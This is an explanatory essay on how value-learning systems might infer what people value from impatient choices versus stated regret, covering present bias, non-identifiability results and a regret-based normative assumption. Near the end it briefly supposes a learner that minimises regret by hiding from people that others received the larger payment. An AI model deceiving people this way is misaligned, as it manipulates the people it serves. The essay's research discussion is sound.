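# Stated reflective endorsement and revealed time preference as evidence of what people value

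## What impatient choices reveal and what they leave open

A person who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow may also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Both choices offer $10 more for waiting one more day, but the person waits only when both payments are about a month away. Economists who study intertemporal choice, or trade-offs between costs and benefits at different times, call this a preference reversal. Many people who take the smaller sum also say they wish they were more patient, so their choices conflict with the preference they state on reflection.

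Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, give the example and cite experiments that found such reversals in people and in pigeons. They also caution that the experiments compared preferences held at a single time, a point later discussions often omit. The experiments did not check whether someone who today prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days would take the $100 thirty days later. That they would is an inference, which holds only if the person's way of discounting stays the same in the meantime.

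The difference between what people choose and what they say they value matters to anyone acting on another person's behalf. It matters particularly to designers of value learners, which are systems that infer what a person values from evidence such as choices or statements, and then act on it. Much current practice relies on choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a paper on bias in how people interact with AI, notes that developers train reward models (the components that score an AI system's outputs) directly on human comparisons, assuming that users' choices reflect what they truly prefer.

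### The discount factor and present bias

The standard economic model, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, represents a person's whole attitude to time with one number, the discount factor δ. This is the weight a person gives to an outcome one period later relative to the same outcome now. An outcome k periods away gets a weight of δ^k. Samuelson offered this as a convenient form and disavowed any connection between the utility in it and welfare.

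A constant daily discount factor, δ, cannot produce the reversal, because adding the same delay to both options never changes their order. If money is counted at face value, so that $110 is worth 1.1 times as much as $100, taking $100 today over $110 tomorrow requires 100 > 110δ, so δ must be below about 0.909. Preferring $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days requires 110δ³¹ > 100δ³⁰. Dividing both sides by δ³⁰ gives 110δ > 100, so δ must be above about 0.909.

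The usual repair adds a second number. Present bias, written β, is an extra weight below 1 on everything that is not immediate, and β = 1 means no present bias. An outcome now has weight 1, and an outcome k periods ahead has weight βδ^k. Phelps and Pollak introduced the form in 1968 to study altruism between generations, Jon Elster applied it to individual decisions in 1979, and David Laibson and others later used it to explain why people save less than they had planned to. With δ = 1 and β = 0.8 the reversal appears at once:

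| | $100, sooner | $110, later |
|---|---|---|
| Today against tomorrow | 100 | 0.8 × 110 = 88 |
| 30 days against 31 days | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 0.8 × 110 = 88 |

In the top row, β shrinks only the later sum, while in the bottom row it shrinks both sums and cancels out. With δ = 1, any β below 0.909 has the same effect as 0.8. Someone's revealed time preference is the weighting of sooner against later outcomes that their choices imply, expressed here as the β and δ that best fit those choices.

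*Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) accounts for the same kind of reversal with a different model, using preferences that an observer could describe as random discounting. There is also some doubt about how much of the wider evidence for declining impatience reflects a special preference for the present. Frederick and colleagues report an experiment in which Daniel Read found roughly equal discount rates for three successive eight-month intervals. But the rate for the whole two years was lower than the three rates compounded, as if people discount more when a period is divided into parts.

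People with present bias also differ in whether they foresee it, and are called sophisticated if they do and naive if they don't. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership. Joining has a payoff of −1, exercising in the next period has a payoff of −16, and the benefit in the period after that is 30. The example uses a hyperbolic discount curve, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 on the three periods, in place of β and δ. At the start, joining and then exercising has a total value of −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the plan looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising has a value of −16 + 15 = −1, so they would rather go home. A naive person therefore buys the membership and never uses it, while a sophisticated person foresees this and does not buy it.

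### Mistake, belief or value

A β of 0.8 describes the two choices without explaining them, and at least three quite different people would make both.

One of them is making a mistake. This person cares equally about money today and tomorrow, and on calm reflection would judge $110 better than $100, but the nearness of the cash distorts the decision. The idea that impatience can be a mistake is much older than β. In 1889 Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk blamed impatience on a poor ability to imagine future wants, and in 1920 Arthur Pigou wrote that "our telescopic faculty is defective".

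Another person has no present bias (δ = 1 and β = 1) but thinks that any money they do not receive today has a 20% chance of never arriving. Tomorrow's $110 then has an expected value of 0.8 × 110 = $88, against a certain $100 today. For the same choice a month ahead, the expected values are $80 and $88. Every entry in the table and both choices stay the same. If one in five delayed payments does fail, this person's belief is correct.

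Whether doubt about the offer reverses the person's choice depends on the form the risk takes. If the offer instead has a 20% chance of collapsing each day, waiting the last day always reduces its expected value by a fifth, however far off that day is, and the person takes the smaller sum in both cases. A constant risk like this acts like a low δ. In *Strotz Meets Allais*, Halevy notes this similarity for people who maximise expected utility, then shows that it breaks down for people who give certainty disproportionate weight. Because only the present is certain, a risky future is enough to make them present-biased. In *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time*, Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito (2019) later characterised the link in both directions for someone who believes that only present consumption is certain.

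An experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma, reported by Frederick and colleagues, supports this. They offered one group 100 florins immediately or 110 florins in a month, and 82% took the immediate sum. A second group chose between a 50% chance of the immediate sum and a 50% chance of the later one, and only 39% preferred the immediate one. A special regard for certainty predicts this fall. Neither the 20% doubt nor a β of 0.8 does, because halving both probabilities doesn't change which option ranks higher for anyone who simply multiplies values by probabilities. Frederick and colleagues allow that the answers in some discounting studies might not reflect pure time preference at all once one controls for doubt, inflation and expected changes in wealth.

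Doubt about being paid later is unlikely to be the full explanation, however. When the US military shrank, it offered more than 60,000 service members either a lump sum or an annuity. One group could have $22,283 at once or $3,714 a year for eighteen years. The options were equal in value at a discount rate of about 17.5%, while the going interest rate was 7%. Over half of the officers and over 90% of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum. Few payers are more credible than the US government, so it is hard to attribute these choices to fear that the payments would stop. Some of those people may have needed the cash, though, and the case shows steep discounting, not a reversal of preferences.

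The last of the three sincerely values later enjoyment at only 0.8 times the same enjoyment now, and would say so after reflection. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known defence of caring less about one's future. He argued that if fewer of a person's present hopes, loves and ideals will survive into later life, it cannot be irrational to care less about that life. This argument supports a gradual decline in concern over decades better than a sudden drop between today and tomorrow, since people lose hardly any of their ideals overnight. But someone can give the present extra weight without sharing Parfit's reason.

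The right way to help depends on which of the three readings is correct. If the impatience is a mistake, a value learner might help the person by locking the $100 away until tomorrow. If it reflects a belief that the later payment may not come, the learner can help by guaranteeing the payment, and the person will then wait unaided. If it reflects what the person values, the learner should hand over the $100.

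### Why behaviour alone cannot decide

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state the difficulty in general terms in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split behaviour into a reward, which is what a person values, and a planner, which is how well or badly the person pursues it, including every bias and error. Formally, a planner is a function that maps a reward to a policy, which is a rule for what the person does in each situation. A planner-and-reward pair is compatible with a person if it produces the policy the person follows.

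On the mistake reading, the reward counts all dates equally, and the planner multiplies any payoff that is not immediate by 0.8. On the value reading, the factor of 0.8 is part of the reward, and the planner makes no errors. This scheme places beliefs in the planner because they help turn wants into acts. On the belief reading, then, the reward counts all dates equally, and the planner includes the belief that one in five later payments will fail.

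Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. They prove it in one line by choosing a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. More data would not help, because they already assume an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Drawing on earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they also show that whatever a helper does without knowing the person's reward function, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half of the worst possible.

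Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to infer what a person wants, even though most of these pairs are absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any compatible pair has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's choices, so no pair can be much shorter than a description of those choices. Several absurd pairs come very close to that minimum. In one, the person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed choices anyway. In another, the person wants exactly to perform the acts they perform, so they get a point for taking $100 today and a point for picking $110 in 31 days, and the planner always goes for the point. In a third, the signs are reversed, so the person hates exactly those acts and reliably does what they hate.

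Flipping the signs of both the reward and the planner in a sensible pair also leaves the behaviour the same, and adds almost nothing to the pair's length. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish someone who likes money and plans fairly well from someone who dislikes money and plans perversely. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with an informal argument, that a pair people would recognise as reasonable is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it must include how strong each bias is in each circumstance. The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could always design a language in which the favoured answer is short.

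Economists have found a milder version of this problem even when they assume that people are perfectly rational. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods in economics and machine learning for recovering preferences from sequences of choices. A rational person's choices do not jointly determine the discount factor, the reward and the person's beliefs about what leads to what. Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns in a problem with ten situations and two possible actions in each, while complete knowledge of the person's behaviour supplies only ten numbers. Researchers close the gap with assumptions, often that the discount factor is known or that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Neither assumption can be used here, because each assumes an answer to part of the question.

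Skalse and Abate prove that when someone discounts in any way other than exponentially (at a constant rate), as people with present bias do, even unlimited observation generally leaves the reward too ambiguous to work out what that person should do under a different discount function. A learner that watched an impatient person could not, from that alone, work out the patient plan for them.

Some choices do become informative under modest assumptions about how people think. The easiest explanation to test is that an impatient person doubts the later payment will come. If the doubt is about the payer's honesty, and the payer turns up on day 30 with the $100, the doubter now has reason to trust the payer and should wait one more day for the $110, while someone with present bias takes the $100. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), a study of why people give away personal data that they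 say they want to protect, proposes a related test of whether people want commitment or flexibility. Someone who fears temptation may pay to have an option removed, while someone who is uncertain would rather keep the options open.

Some people want commitment. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch let executive-education students at MIT set their own deadlines for three short papers, with a penalty of 1% for each day late. The students could have made everything due at the end of the semester, but many chose earlier dates. This is good evidence that people foresee their own impatience, but it does little to show whether that impatience is a mistake or reflects what they value. Viewed from today, days 30 and 31 count the same for both of the two people described above (80 against 88 in the table), so both have a reason to restrict the choice they will face on day 30.

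### Four things people say about their own choices

Once we have used all the evidence from choices, what remains is what people say. A reflective statement is a person's considered judgment, put into words, about their own choices over time. There are four common kinds: an ideal, an intention, a regret in hindsight and a wish to be more patient. People often treat these as interchangeable, both in surveys and in everyday talk, but they bear on the three readings differently. A statement can rule out a reading if someone who fitted that reading, speaking sincerely and seeing the choice clearly, would have no reason to make the statement.

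An ideal is a judgment about what would be best, such as "the right thing for me today is to wait for the $110". Stating that ideal counts against the value reading, since a person who sincerely favours the present would name the $100. Whether it also counts against the belief reading, that people doubt the later payment will come, depends on whether the speaker is assuming that payment is certain. Someone may make that assumption when describing the ideal choice and still take the $100 in practice. A researcher can tell people to assume that the money will come, but Frederick and colleagues doubt that people do, or even can, accept that instruction.

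An intention such as "next month I will wait" doesn't by itself rule out any of the three readings. All three people prefer the $110 when both sums are a month away, so all three can sincerely plan to wait. A broken intention makes the belief reading hard to defend if the payer has proved reliable and nothing else has changed. But it doesn't distinguish a naive person who is making a mistake from a naive person who values the present, because both would break the plan in the same way.

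Regret in hindsight is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who took $100 because they doubted the later payment will regret the outcome when they see others receive $110, much as a homeowner whose house never burned may wish the insurance premiums back. Someone who took the money because they value the present more may also feel regret, because by the next day they no longer give extra weight to having had the money yesterday. If the person says, "I was sure of the money and took the hundred anyway", that rules out doubt as the explanation for the choice. It rules out a real preference for the present only if the person's later view should override the earlier one. Economists roughly accept this when they apply the long-run criterion and judge a person's welfare as if β were 1.

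Of the four, the wish to be more patient best rules out belief as the explanation for an impatient choice. Someone who takes the $100 out of distrust has reason to want a more dependable payer, but not a different character. Whether the wish also counts against the value reading depends on when the person wants the patience to start. A person with a β of 0.8 who fully endorses it today still gives days 30 and 31 equal weight, so they have every reason to wish that their future selves were more patient. The value reading therefore predicts wishes like "I wish I were more patient from next month on." Only a wish about the present choice counts against that reading, and only if a person's values are the weights they approve of rather than the weights they act on.

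People can also endorse an impatient choice on reflection. Endorsement on reflection is the approval a person gives, or would give, to a choice or trait after thinking it over. If someone says "I have thought about it, and I would take the $100 again even with the $110 guaranteed," doubt about receiving the $110 does not explain the choice and, as far as they can judge, neither does a mistake. Frederick and colleagues maintain that people who depart from the standard model mostly do not think they have erred, even when someone points out the pattern. In one study, participants preferred a salary rising from $23,000 to $27,000 over the same salaries in falling order, and they still did after learning that the falling order would let them consume more in every year. However, that evidence concerns wages, sequences of dinners and the size of rewards, and does not show how people regard the $100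 and $110 reversal when it is shown to them.

Speaking is a kind of behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers statements as well as purchases. To count a statement as evidence against a reading of someone's behaviour, we need a normative assumption. This is a premise that cannot be derived from behaviour and that favours one planner-and-reward pair over others that predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also give reasons to be wary of people's accounts of their own rationality. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle in choice under risk, the participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their answer after hearing an argument for the other one. People have blind spots about their own biases, and their reports of their values can shift with the order of the questions.

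## A learner that infers temptation from choices alone

People's accounts of themselves can be unreliable, so a designer might leave them out and give the learner a theory of temptation instead. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) takes this approach. The program's only evidence about a person is the path they take across a small map on the way to a meal. From that path, it infers probabilities for what the person likes, what they believe and how steeply they discount the future.

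### Walking past the donut shop

The map is a grid with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice sets off on the shortest route to the cafe, but it takes her past a donut branch, and she stops and eats there. A simple preference for the cafe doesn't explain her path well, and neither does a simple preference for donuts, because the other branch was closer to her starting point. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donuts, and eats at the cafe.

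To explain both paths, Evans and colleagues weight each outcome by 1/(1 + kd), where d is the number of steps until the outcome arrives and k sets how steeply the weight falls. This hyperbolic curve replaces β and δ, and with k = 1 and one step per day it produces the same reversal between $100 and $110.

Each restaurant has an immediate utility, received on arrival, and a delayed utility, received one step later, so a donut can be pleasant at first and unpleasant afterwards. The table illustrates the effect using invented values, with k = 1 and no penalty for walking. Donuts give 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, while the cafe gives 2 and then 7.

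| | Undiscounted total | Value from the start | Value two steps from the second donut shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First donut shop, 7 steps away | 4 | 0.58 | |
| Second donut shop, 8 steps away | 4 | 0.51 | 1.83 |
| Cafe by the short route, 10 steps | 9 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Cafe by the long route, 12 steps | 9 | 0.65 | |

At the start, Alice values the cafe more than the donut shop, so she heads for the cafe. Two steps from the donut shop, she values the donuts more and goes in. She is naive, so she did not foresee this change. Beth is sophisticated and can see that the short route would end in donuts worth 0.51, so she takes the long route, worth 0.65.

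The model also allows for randomness. An agent takes an action with probability proportional to e^(α × expected utility), so an agent with α = 0 chooses at random and one with a high α almost always chooses the best action.

### Running the model backwards

The learner is given only the path. It starts with a large set of possible people, who differ in their utilities, their beliefs about which restaurants are open, their k and α, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. By Bayes' rule, each candidate's posterior probability is proportional to their prior probability times the probability that they would take that path. Evans and colleagues gave each of these characteristics a uniform prior over a limited range.

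The two main explanations for Alice's walk are that her choices are very random or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than donuts, since she set out for it, but not so much more that she would have kept walking.

If the learner doesn't assume that Beth knows everything, it can explain her walk in another way. Suppose the noodle shop is closed. She may have wanted noodles, found the door locked and settled for the cafe. Self-restraint and ignorance could each produce this path, so the learner keeps both possibilities open.

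In three episodes, one agent eats donuts twice and takes Beth's detour to the cafe once. The model gives a probability of 0.59 (± 0.05) that this agent prefers the cafe. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as noise. The detour matters so much because someone who simply likes donuts has no reason to walk further to avoid them. When Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of high randomness, which makes the detour harder to dismiss, the probability that the agent prefers the cafe rose.

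### How people read the same walks

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the walks, reasoning that people have practice at working out what others want in simple, familiar settings. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's and rated four explanations for it. The highest-rated explanation was that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. But participants had already seen two episodes suggesting the character preferred the cafe, and they knew the character had accurate information. The ratings show that people recognise temptation when they already have evidence of the preference, which is easier than working out the preference from the walk.

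The second experiment removed those hints. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk in their own words and 40 explained Beth's. They now favoured explanations based on false beliefs and ordinary preferences over temptation. One wrote that the man did not know there was a closer donut shop. The model also ranked temptation lower, because temptation fits these walks only within a narrow range of utilities.

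In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes and 54% of them judged that the agent preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 0.59 and report a 95% margin of error of 7 points. For 27 people out of 50, the margin is closer to 14 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The two figures also measure different things, since 54% is a share of people and 0.59 is a degree of confidence.

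Even close agreement with human judgments would show only that the model interprets behaviour as people do. The walker is a character on a grid, so it has no real preference to check the model's answer against. Evans and colleagues say that finding an alternative to human judgments is a priority for further work.

### Why the donuts count as a mistake

In this model, a person prefers the cafe if its undiscounted total is higher, as with 9 against 4 in the table. One could instead define preference by the weights a person applies when choosing. Under that definition, the same person, with the same utilities and the same k, preferred donuts both times they ate them. The two definitions predict the same steps, so observing more walks could not help decide between them.

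The choice between them is a normative assumption. Evans and colleagues treat undiscounted utility as the preference and discounting as part of the planner, so temptation counts as an error before there are any data. Given that assumption, the walks give evidence about the utilities and k, but they don't show that the person was wrong to eat the donuts.

Even with the definition settled, the learner needs extra assumptions to reach an answer. The undiscounted ranking is the one a patient person would have, and Skalse and Abate proved that an impatient person's behaviour generally doesn't determine it. Evans and colleagues narrow the possibilities by attaching utilities to a few restaurants and limiting the range of those utilities.

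Their paper opens with a more familiar case, a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. They warn that a model could predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what the person values. The example is persuasive because it includes the wish and the regret, which other people usually learn about from what the smoker says. The model, however, has data only on the smoking. It could find signs of a struggle if the smoker sometimes did something like Beth's detour, such as leaving the packet at home. Without such behaviour, it would have little evidence to distinguish this smoker from a contented one.

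In slides for a talk on the paper, Evans and colleagues argue for relying on choices because people act on preferences they cannot report in numbers, such as those behind driving skill. This is a good reason not to ask people for their utility functions, but a weaker reason to ignore a statement like "I wish I could quit", which involves no numbers.

### Adding a statement

The same Bayesian method can handle a statement. The extension that follows is an illustration and not part of Evans and colleagues' work. Suppose that after the three episodes the agent says, "I wish I had gone to the cafe." The learner multiplies the odds that the agent prefers the cafe by this ratio:

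P(statement, if the agent prefers the cafe) / P(statement, if the agent prefers donuts)

A probability of 0.59 equals odds of about 1.44 to 1. If people who prefer the cafe are twice as likely to make the statement as people who don't, the odds double to 2.88 to 1 and the probability rises to about 0.74. If everyone makes the statement because it sounds good, the odds don't change and the probability stays at 0.59. How strongly the same statement counts as evidence therefore depends on a model of why people say things, which can be called a reporting model.

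The result depends heavily on that ratio. If the learner began with even odds between the two restaurants, three episodes of walking moved the odds only from 1 to 1.44, so one remark with a ratio of 2 shifts them more than all three episodes did.

Real populations are probably mixed. In a hypothetical example, half of all people make the remark after every donut, whatever they prefer. Among the rest, 40% of those who prefer the cafe make it on any given occasion, against 20% of those who prefer donuts. Overall, 70% of people who prefer the cafe and 60% of those who prefer donuts make the remark, so hearing it once raises the probability that the speaker prefers the cafe from 0.59 to only about 0.63.

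Hearing the remark after both donut visits lowers the figure slightly, to about 0.62, because repetition makes it more likely that the speaker always says it. A learner that treated the two remarks as independent, each with a ratio of 2, would arrive at 0.85 instead.

The statement of regret the next day raises the probability that the cafe has the higher undiscounted total, which is how the model defines preferring it. But the statement may not help distinguish someone who ate the donut by mistake from someone who sincerely gives more weight to the present. If both are equally likely to express regret, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the statement is no evidence for one explanation over the other.

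Researchers have built reporting models for other kinds of speech. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) models how an utterance carries information about a person's reward both directly and through the action it suggests. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) combines what people do with what they tell a partner to do, and uses a language model to estimate how likely each instruction is under each possible goal. The ratio is harder to estimate for a regret, because someone expressing regret may want sympathy or to make a good impression, while someone giving an instruction usually wants the listener to act on it.

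Measuring it directly would require people whose real preferences the researcher already knew. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that if experimenters are wrong about the biases in people's behaviour or explicit reports, they will stay wrong about what those people want. Chan and colleagues therefore used simulated people whose rewards they had set.

### What later work on biases has added

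Later research has mostly kept to behaviour and asked how much the learner's assumptions about human error matter. In a 2017 post on wrongly specified models, Steinhardt and Evans describe a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. After six days of delay, a learner that assumes rational choice with random noise infers with near certainty that she doesn't care about the paper, while one that allows for hyperbolic discounting never reaches that conclusion.

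A learner can predict behaviour accurately and still make this kind of mistake. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring work predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time.

Help based on a wrong theory can also do harm. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) models people as having two decision systems and adapts a learning algorithm to recover their true goals, so that its interventions help rather than hinder them.

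In their simulations, Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could be worse than keeping the prior. When the learner modelled the bias correctly, biased behaviour could reveal more than rational behaviour. In a driving task with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead all behaved alike and revealed almost nothing about which reward they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead revealed about half the information needed to tell the four apart. Beth's detour is similarly informative, because without the temptation she would have had no reason to take it. In many cases the learner did not need the exact strength of the bias, as long as it assumed the right type.

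A designer who doesn't know an agent's type might try to learn it from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated agents that included naive and sophisticated ones. One version of their learner assumed at the start that the agent was close to optimal, and another inferred the planner and the reward together without that assumption. For the naive agent, the version without the assumption predicted actions better, at 71% against 62%. But it learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted, since acting on the reward it inferred earned only 2.6% of what was possible, against 87.5% for the other version.

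Shah and colleagues also gave the learner the reward for some tasks, so that it could first learn the agent's errors from those. This raised the score for the naive agent to 91%. For a real person, information about the reward has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour under study, and asking the person is an obvious source.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) went further in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, supplying the reward throughout and inferring only the biases. They simulated 1,000 drivers who tended to notice or overlook particular hazards. A tendency to ignore traffic cones was easier to recover than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a car was ten times as large, so the simulated drivers mostly attended to the cars despite the bias, and the bias affected their behavior less.

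Two papers question whether a person has one fixed way of planning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work, including the donut model, assumes a human policy that stays the same over time, and instead studies people who are still learning. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), Kim, Jeong and colleagues let the planning horizon change from moment to moment and fitted their model to data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. The model correctly predicted 65% of actions in the first task and 72% in the second, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method. A program that copied people's actions without inferring any reward did better still, at 69% and 79%.

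Kim and colleagues state that inferring a reward requires an assumption about how the person plans. Unlike the donut model, their study also used people's descriptions of themselves. On the highway, drivers who rated themselves as more impulsive changed their planning horizon more when they came up behind another car, and the link held after controlling for their scores in the task. But Kim and colleagues used those questionnaires to test the planner. They compared the inferred reward with the one from the standard method and with the participants' actions, not with anything the participants said they wanted.

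## Treating expressed regret as evidence of what a person values

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's reward from their planner. In *Normative assumptions: regret* (2017), Armstrong suggests that a value learner could begin to separate them by assuming that "feelings and expressions of regret encode true reward information". If someone says they are sorry they took the $100, the learner can then rule out every planner-and-reward pair in which they valued taking it over waiting.

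Armstrong starts from the fact that people constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree. For example, people tend to offer more for a product after hearing an irrelevant high number. Nearly everyone regards this tendency, called anchoring, as a bias, and almost nobody argues that people value paying prices close to numbers they have just heard. People can't reach such judgments from observation alone, so they must also rely on assumptions. Armstrong's first candidate for an assumption that a designer could write down is that expressed regret is evidence of what a person values.

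### Part of the definition

Researchers use a normative assumption to choose between pairs that predict the same behaviour, so no later observation can show that they chose wrongly. Armstrong concludes that the assumption is part of the definition of a person's reward, not a way to discover a reward that was already there. Similarly, a statistician who changes the basket of goods in a price index changes what the inflation figure means and doesn't measure the old figure more accurately.

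A program can implement this assumption in two equivalent ways. It can apply an extra update to the odds between two pairs when it observes an expression of regret, or it can adjust the prior odds before it observes anything. Sometimes only one of these is computationally feasible.

On this account, the likelihood ratio for "I wish I had gone to the cafe" cannot be measured from empirical data alone. To measure it, a researcher must already know the speakers' preferences, and any method of establishing those preferences requires a normative assumption.

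Armstrong accepts the odd consequences. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he imagines a superintelligent AI that has all the world's video feeds and predicts human behaviour perfectly, yet concludes that people are fully rational, and he writes, "It would not be wrong." A reader of the regret post objected that Armstrong was assuming moral anti-realism, roughly the view that there are no moral facts independent of people's attitudes, and said that a realist stance could explain the post equally well. A realist could treat regret as fallible evidence and run the same calculation. If the result looked wrong, the realist could say that the learner had missed the person's values, whereas Armstrong could say only that the designers had chosen a definition that was poor by their own judgment.

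### The sword and the iPhone

Armstrong's example is a person who has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and who then says either "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". The person's reward has four terms:

reward = a·[sword] + b·["happy"] + c·["happy" after the sword] + d·["happy" after the iPhone]

Each bracket equals 1 if its description is true and 0 if it isn't, and the weights can be positive or negative. The weight a is how much more the person values the sword than the iPhone, b is how much they like saying "happy" whatever the gift, and c and d adjust that liking for each gift. Armstrong treats the remarks as acts with no meaning of their own, so a person might enjoy saying "happy" for any reason.

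Suppose the person says "happy" after the sword and "unhappy" after the iPhone. Armstrong considers two planners, a fully rational one that always picks the act with the highest reward and a fully anti-rational one that always picks the act with the lowest. If the person is rational, saying "happy" after the sword must be worth at least as much as saying "unhappy", so b + c ≥ 0. After the iPhone, saying "happy" must be worth no more than saying "unhappy", so b + d ≤ 0. Together these give c ≥ −b ≥ d. If the person is anti-rational, the inequalities reverse, giving c ≤ −b ≤ d.

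Neither condition mentions a. Chance hands out the gift, so the remarks are the only thing the person chooses, and without a further assumption they are no guide to which gift the person wanted. The regret assumption supplies the missing condition, a ≥ 0. Leaving aside people who don't care either way, it removes two of the four possible kinds of person:

| Planner | Gift they want | What they want to say | Under the regret assumption |
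|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Sword | The truth | Still possible |
| Rational | iPhone | A lie | Ruled out |
| Anti-rational | Sword | A lie, but they bungle it | Still possible |
| Anti-rational | iPhone | The truth, but they bungle it | Ruled out |

The bungling liar wants the sword and wants to hide that, but is so bad at lying that they tell the truth both times. The assumption doesn't rule them out, because it requires only that the remark match what the person feels about the gift, not that they meant it to match. The learner can now choose the right gift, but it can't determine whether this person is competent, which it needs to do to interpret anything else they do. If the person is anti-rational, for example, ordering tea means they wanted coffee.

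### Adding choices and simplicity

Armstrong then lets the person act to raise or lower their chance of getting the sword. If they later say they wanted it, they look rational if they tried to get it and anti-rational if they tried to avoid it. But the person now makes two decisions, so the learner also has to consider planners that are rational about gifts and anti-rational about words, or the reverse.

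A preference for simple explanations helps here, because a mixed planner takes longer to describe. If the mixture needs ten extra bits, a standard simplicity prior makes it about a thousand times less probable. Repeating the experiment with variations also rules out planners that fit the first trial by chance. If the person's actions keep matching their stated feelings, the learner can conclude that the person is most likely rational.

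Simplicity failed to identify the reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem partly because flipping the signs of both planner and reward added almost no complexity. The regret assumption rules out that flip by fixing the sign of a.

This success depends on considering only a few planners. The assumption would also fail to rule out the planner from the theorem's proof, which outputs the observed behaviour whatever the reward. Including that planner would not change the conclusion about the gifts, because the assumption already ranks the sword above the iPhone. But the learner could then infer nothing from choices the person has never expressed regret about.

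### Armstrong's doubts about regret

Armstrong answers "kinda?" to the question of whether treating expressed regret as evidence of values gives a good definition of what people value. Someone commenting on a gift may be speaking privately, or to a beloved but formal relative who has just given them a present. They may even be talking about a different one.

Listing the exceptions undoes the simplicity argument, which worked because the statements were always right and the rational planner was short. Each exception, such as for remarks made in front of relatives, at work or after a bad day, adds length. A learner that can add exceptions freely can also discount any inconvenient remark, just as it could previously attribute any inconvenient choice to a bias. Armstrong thinks the weaker assumption that stated regret is often correct is still useful, but that getting the most out of it would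 take a much better understanding of regret.

A designer could instead try to make people's statements fit a simple assumption. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers can influence people to express preferences in a way that better matches the model a learning algorithm assumes. Coaching people on how to express regret could change which regrets they voice, and the algorithm would then treat the coach's ideas about saving as the saver's own.

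Armstrong also warns that a learner needs other normative assumptions to balance this one, or it will just minimise regret. It could then stop people regretting the $100 by hiding from them that others received $110.

Some regrets don't rank the options. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagines a "hyperregret disorder" in which a person regrets every choice they make, so their regret carries no information. Pruss (2025) notes in *An immediate regret principle* that even someone without such a disorder will regret taking either of two boxes in some stories about a being who predicts people's choices. This can happen if a reliable predictor puts money only in the box the person will leave behind. Interpreting the regret as a ranking of the boxes would put B above A if the person took A, and A above B if they took B. In both cases, the regret accurately reflects their wish for the money.

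### Asking people which regrets they mean

Armstrong suggests learning when regret is reliable by asking people whether the regret they or others expressed in a given situation was likely to be genuine. A learner that assumes the answers are correct could pick up the exceptions without a designer listing them. For instance, someone might explain that they always praise their aunt's presents but complain honestly to friends.

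But the explanation is itself another statement. In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017), Armstrong makes this point about training a learner on a database of labelled lies. People supply the labels, so the designer is still relying on what people say, this time about other statements. Someone who would mislead a listener about a gift might also falsely claim to have been sincere. If other people do the labelling, the learner interprets one group's statements through another group's biases. Armstrong asks whether anyone would be comfortable defining human values as whatever machine learning extracts from a mass of such statements and statements about statements. He expects this definition to be somewhat useful but to fail hideously in unusual cases.

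The designer has to stop the regress at some level and assume that answers at that level are true. Moving up a level still helps if people are more candid there. A person may find it easier to admit that people in general exaggerate their regrets about money than to admit exaggerating one of their own. But Armstrong and Mindermann give a reason not to stop at a person's judgment of their own rationality. They cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so whether someone judges behaviour irrational depends partly on their culture.

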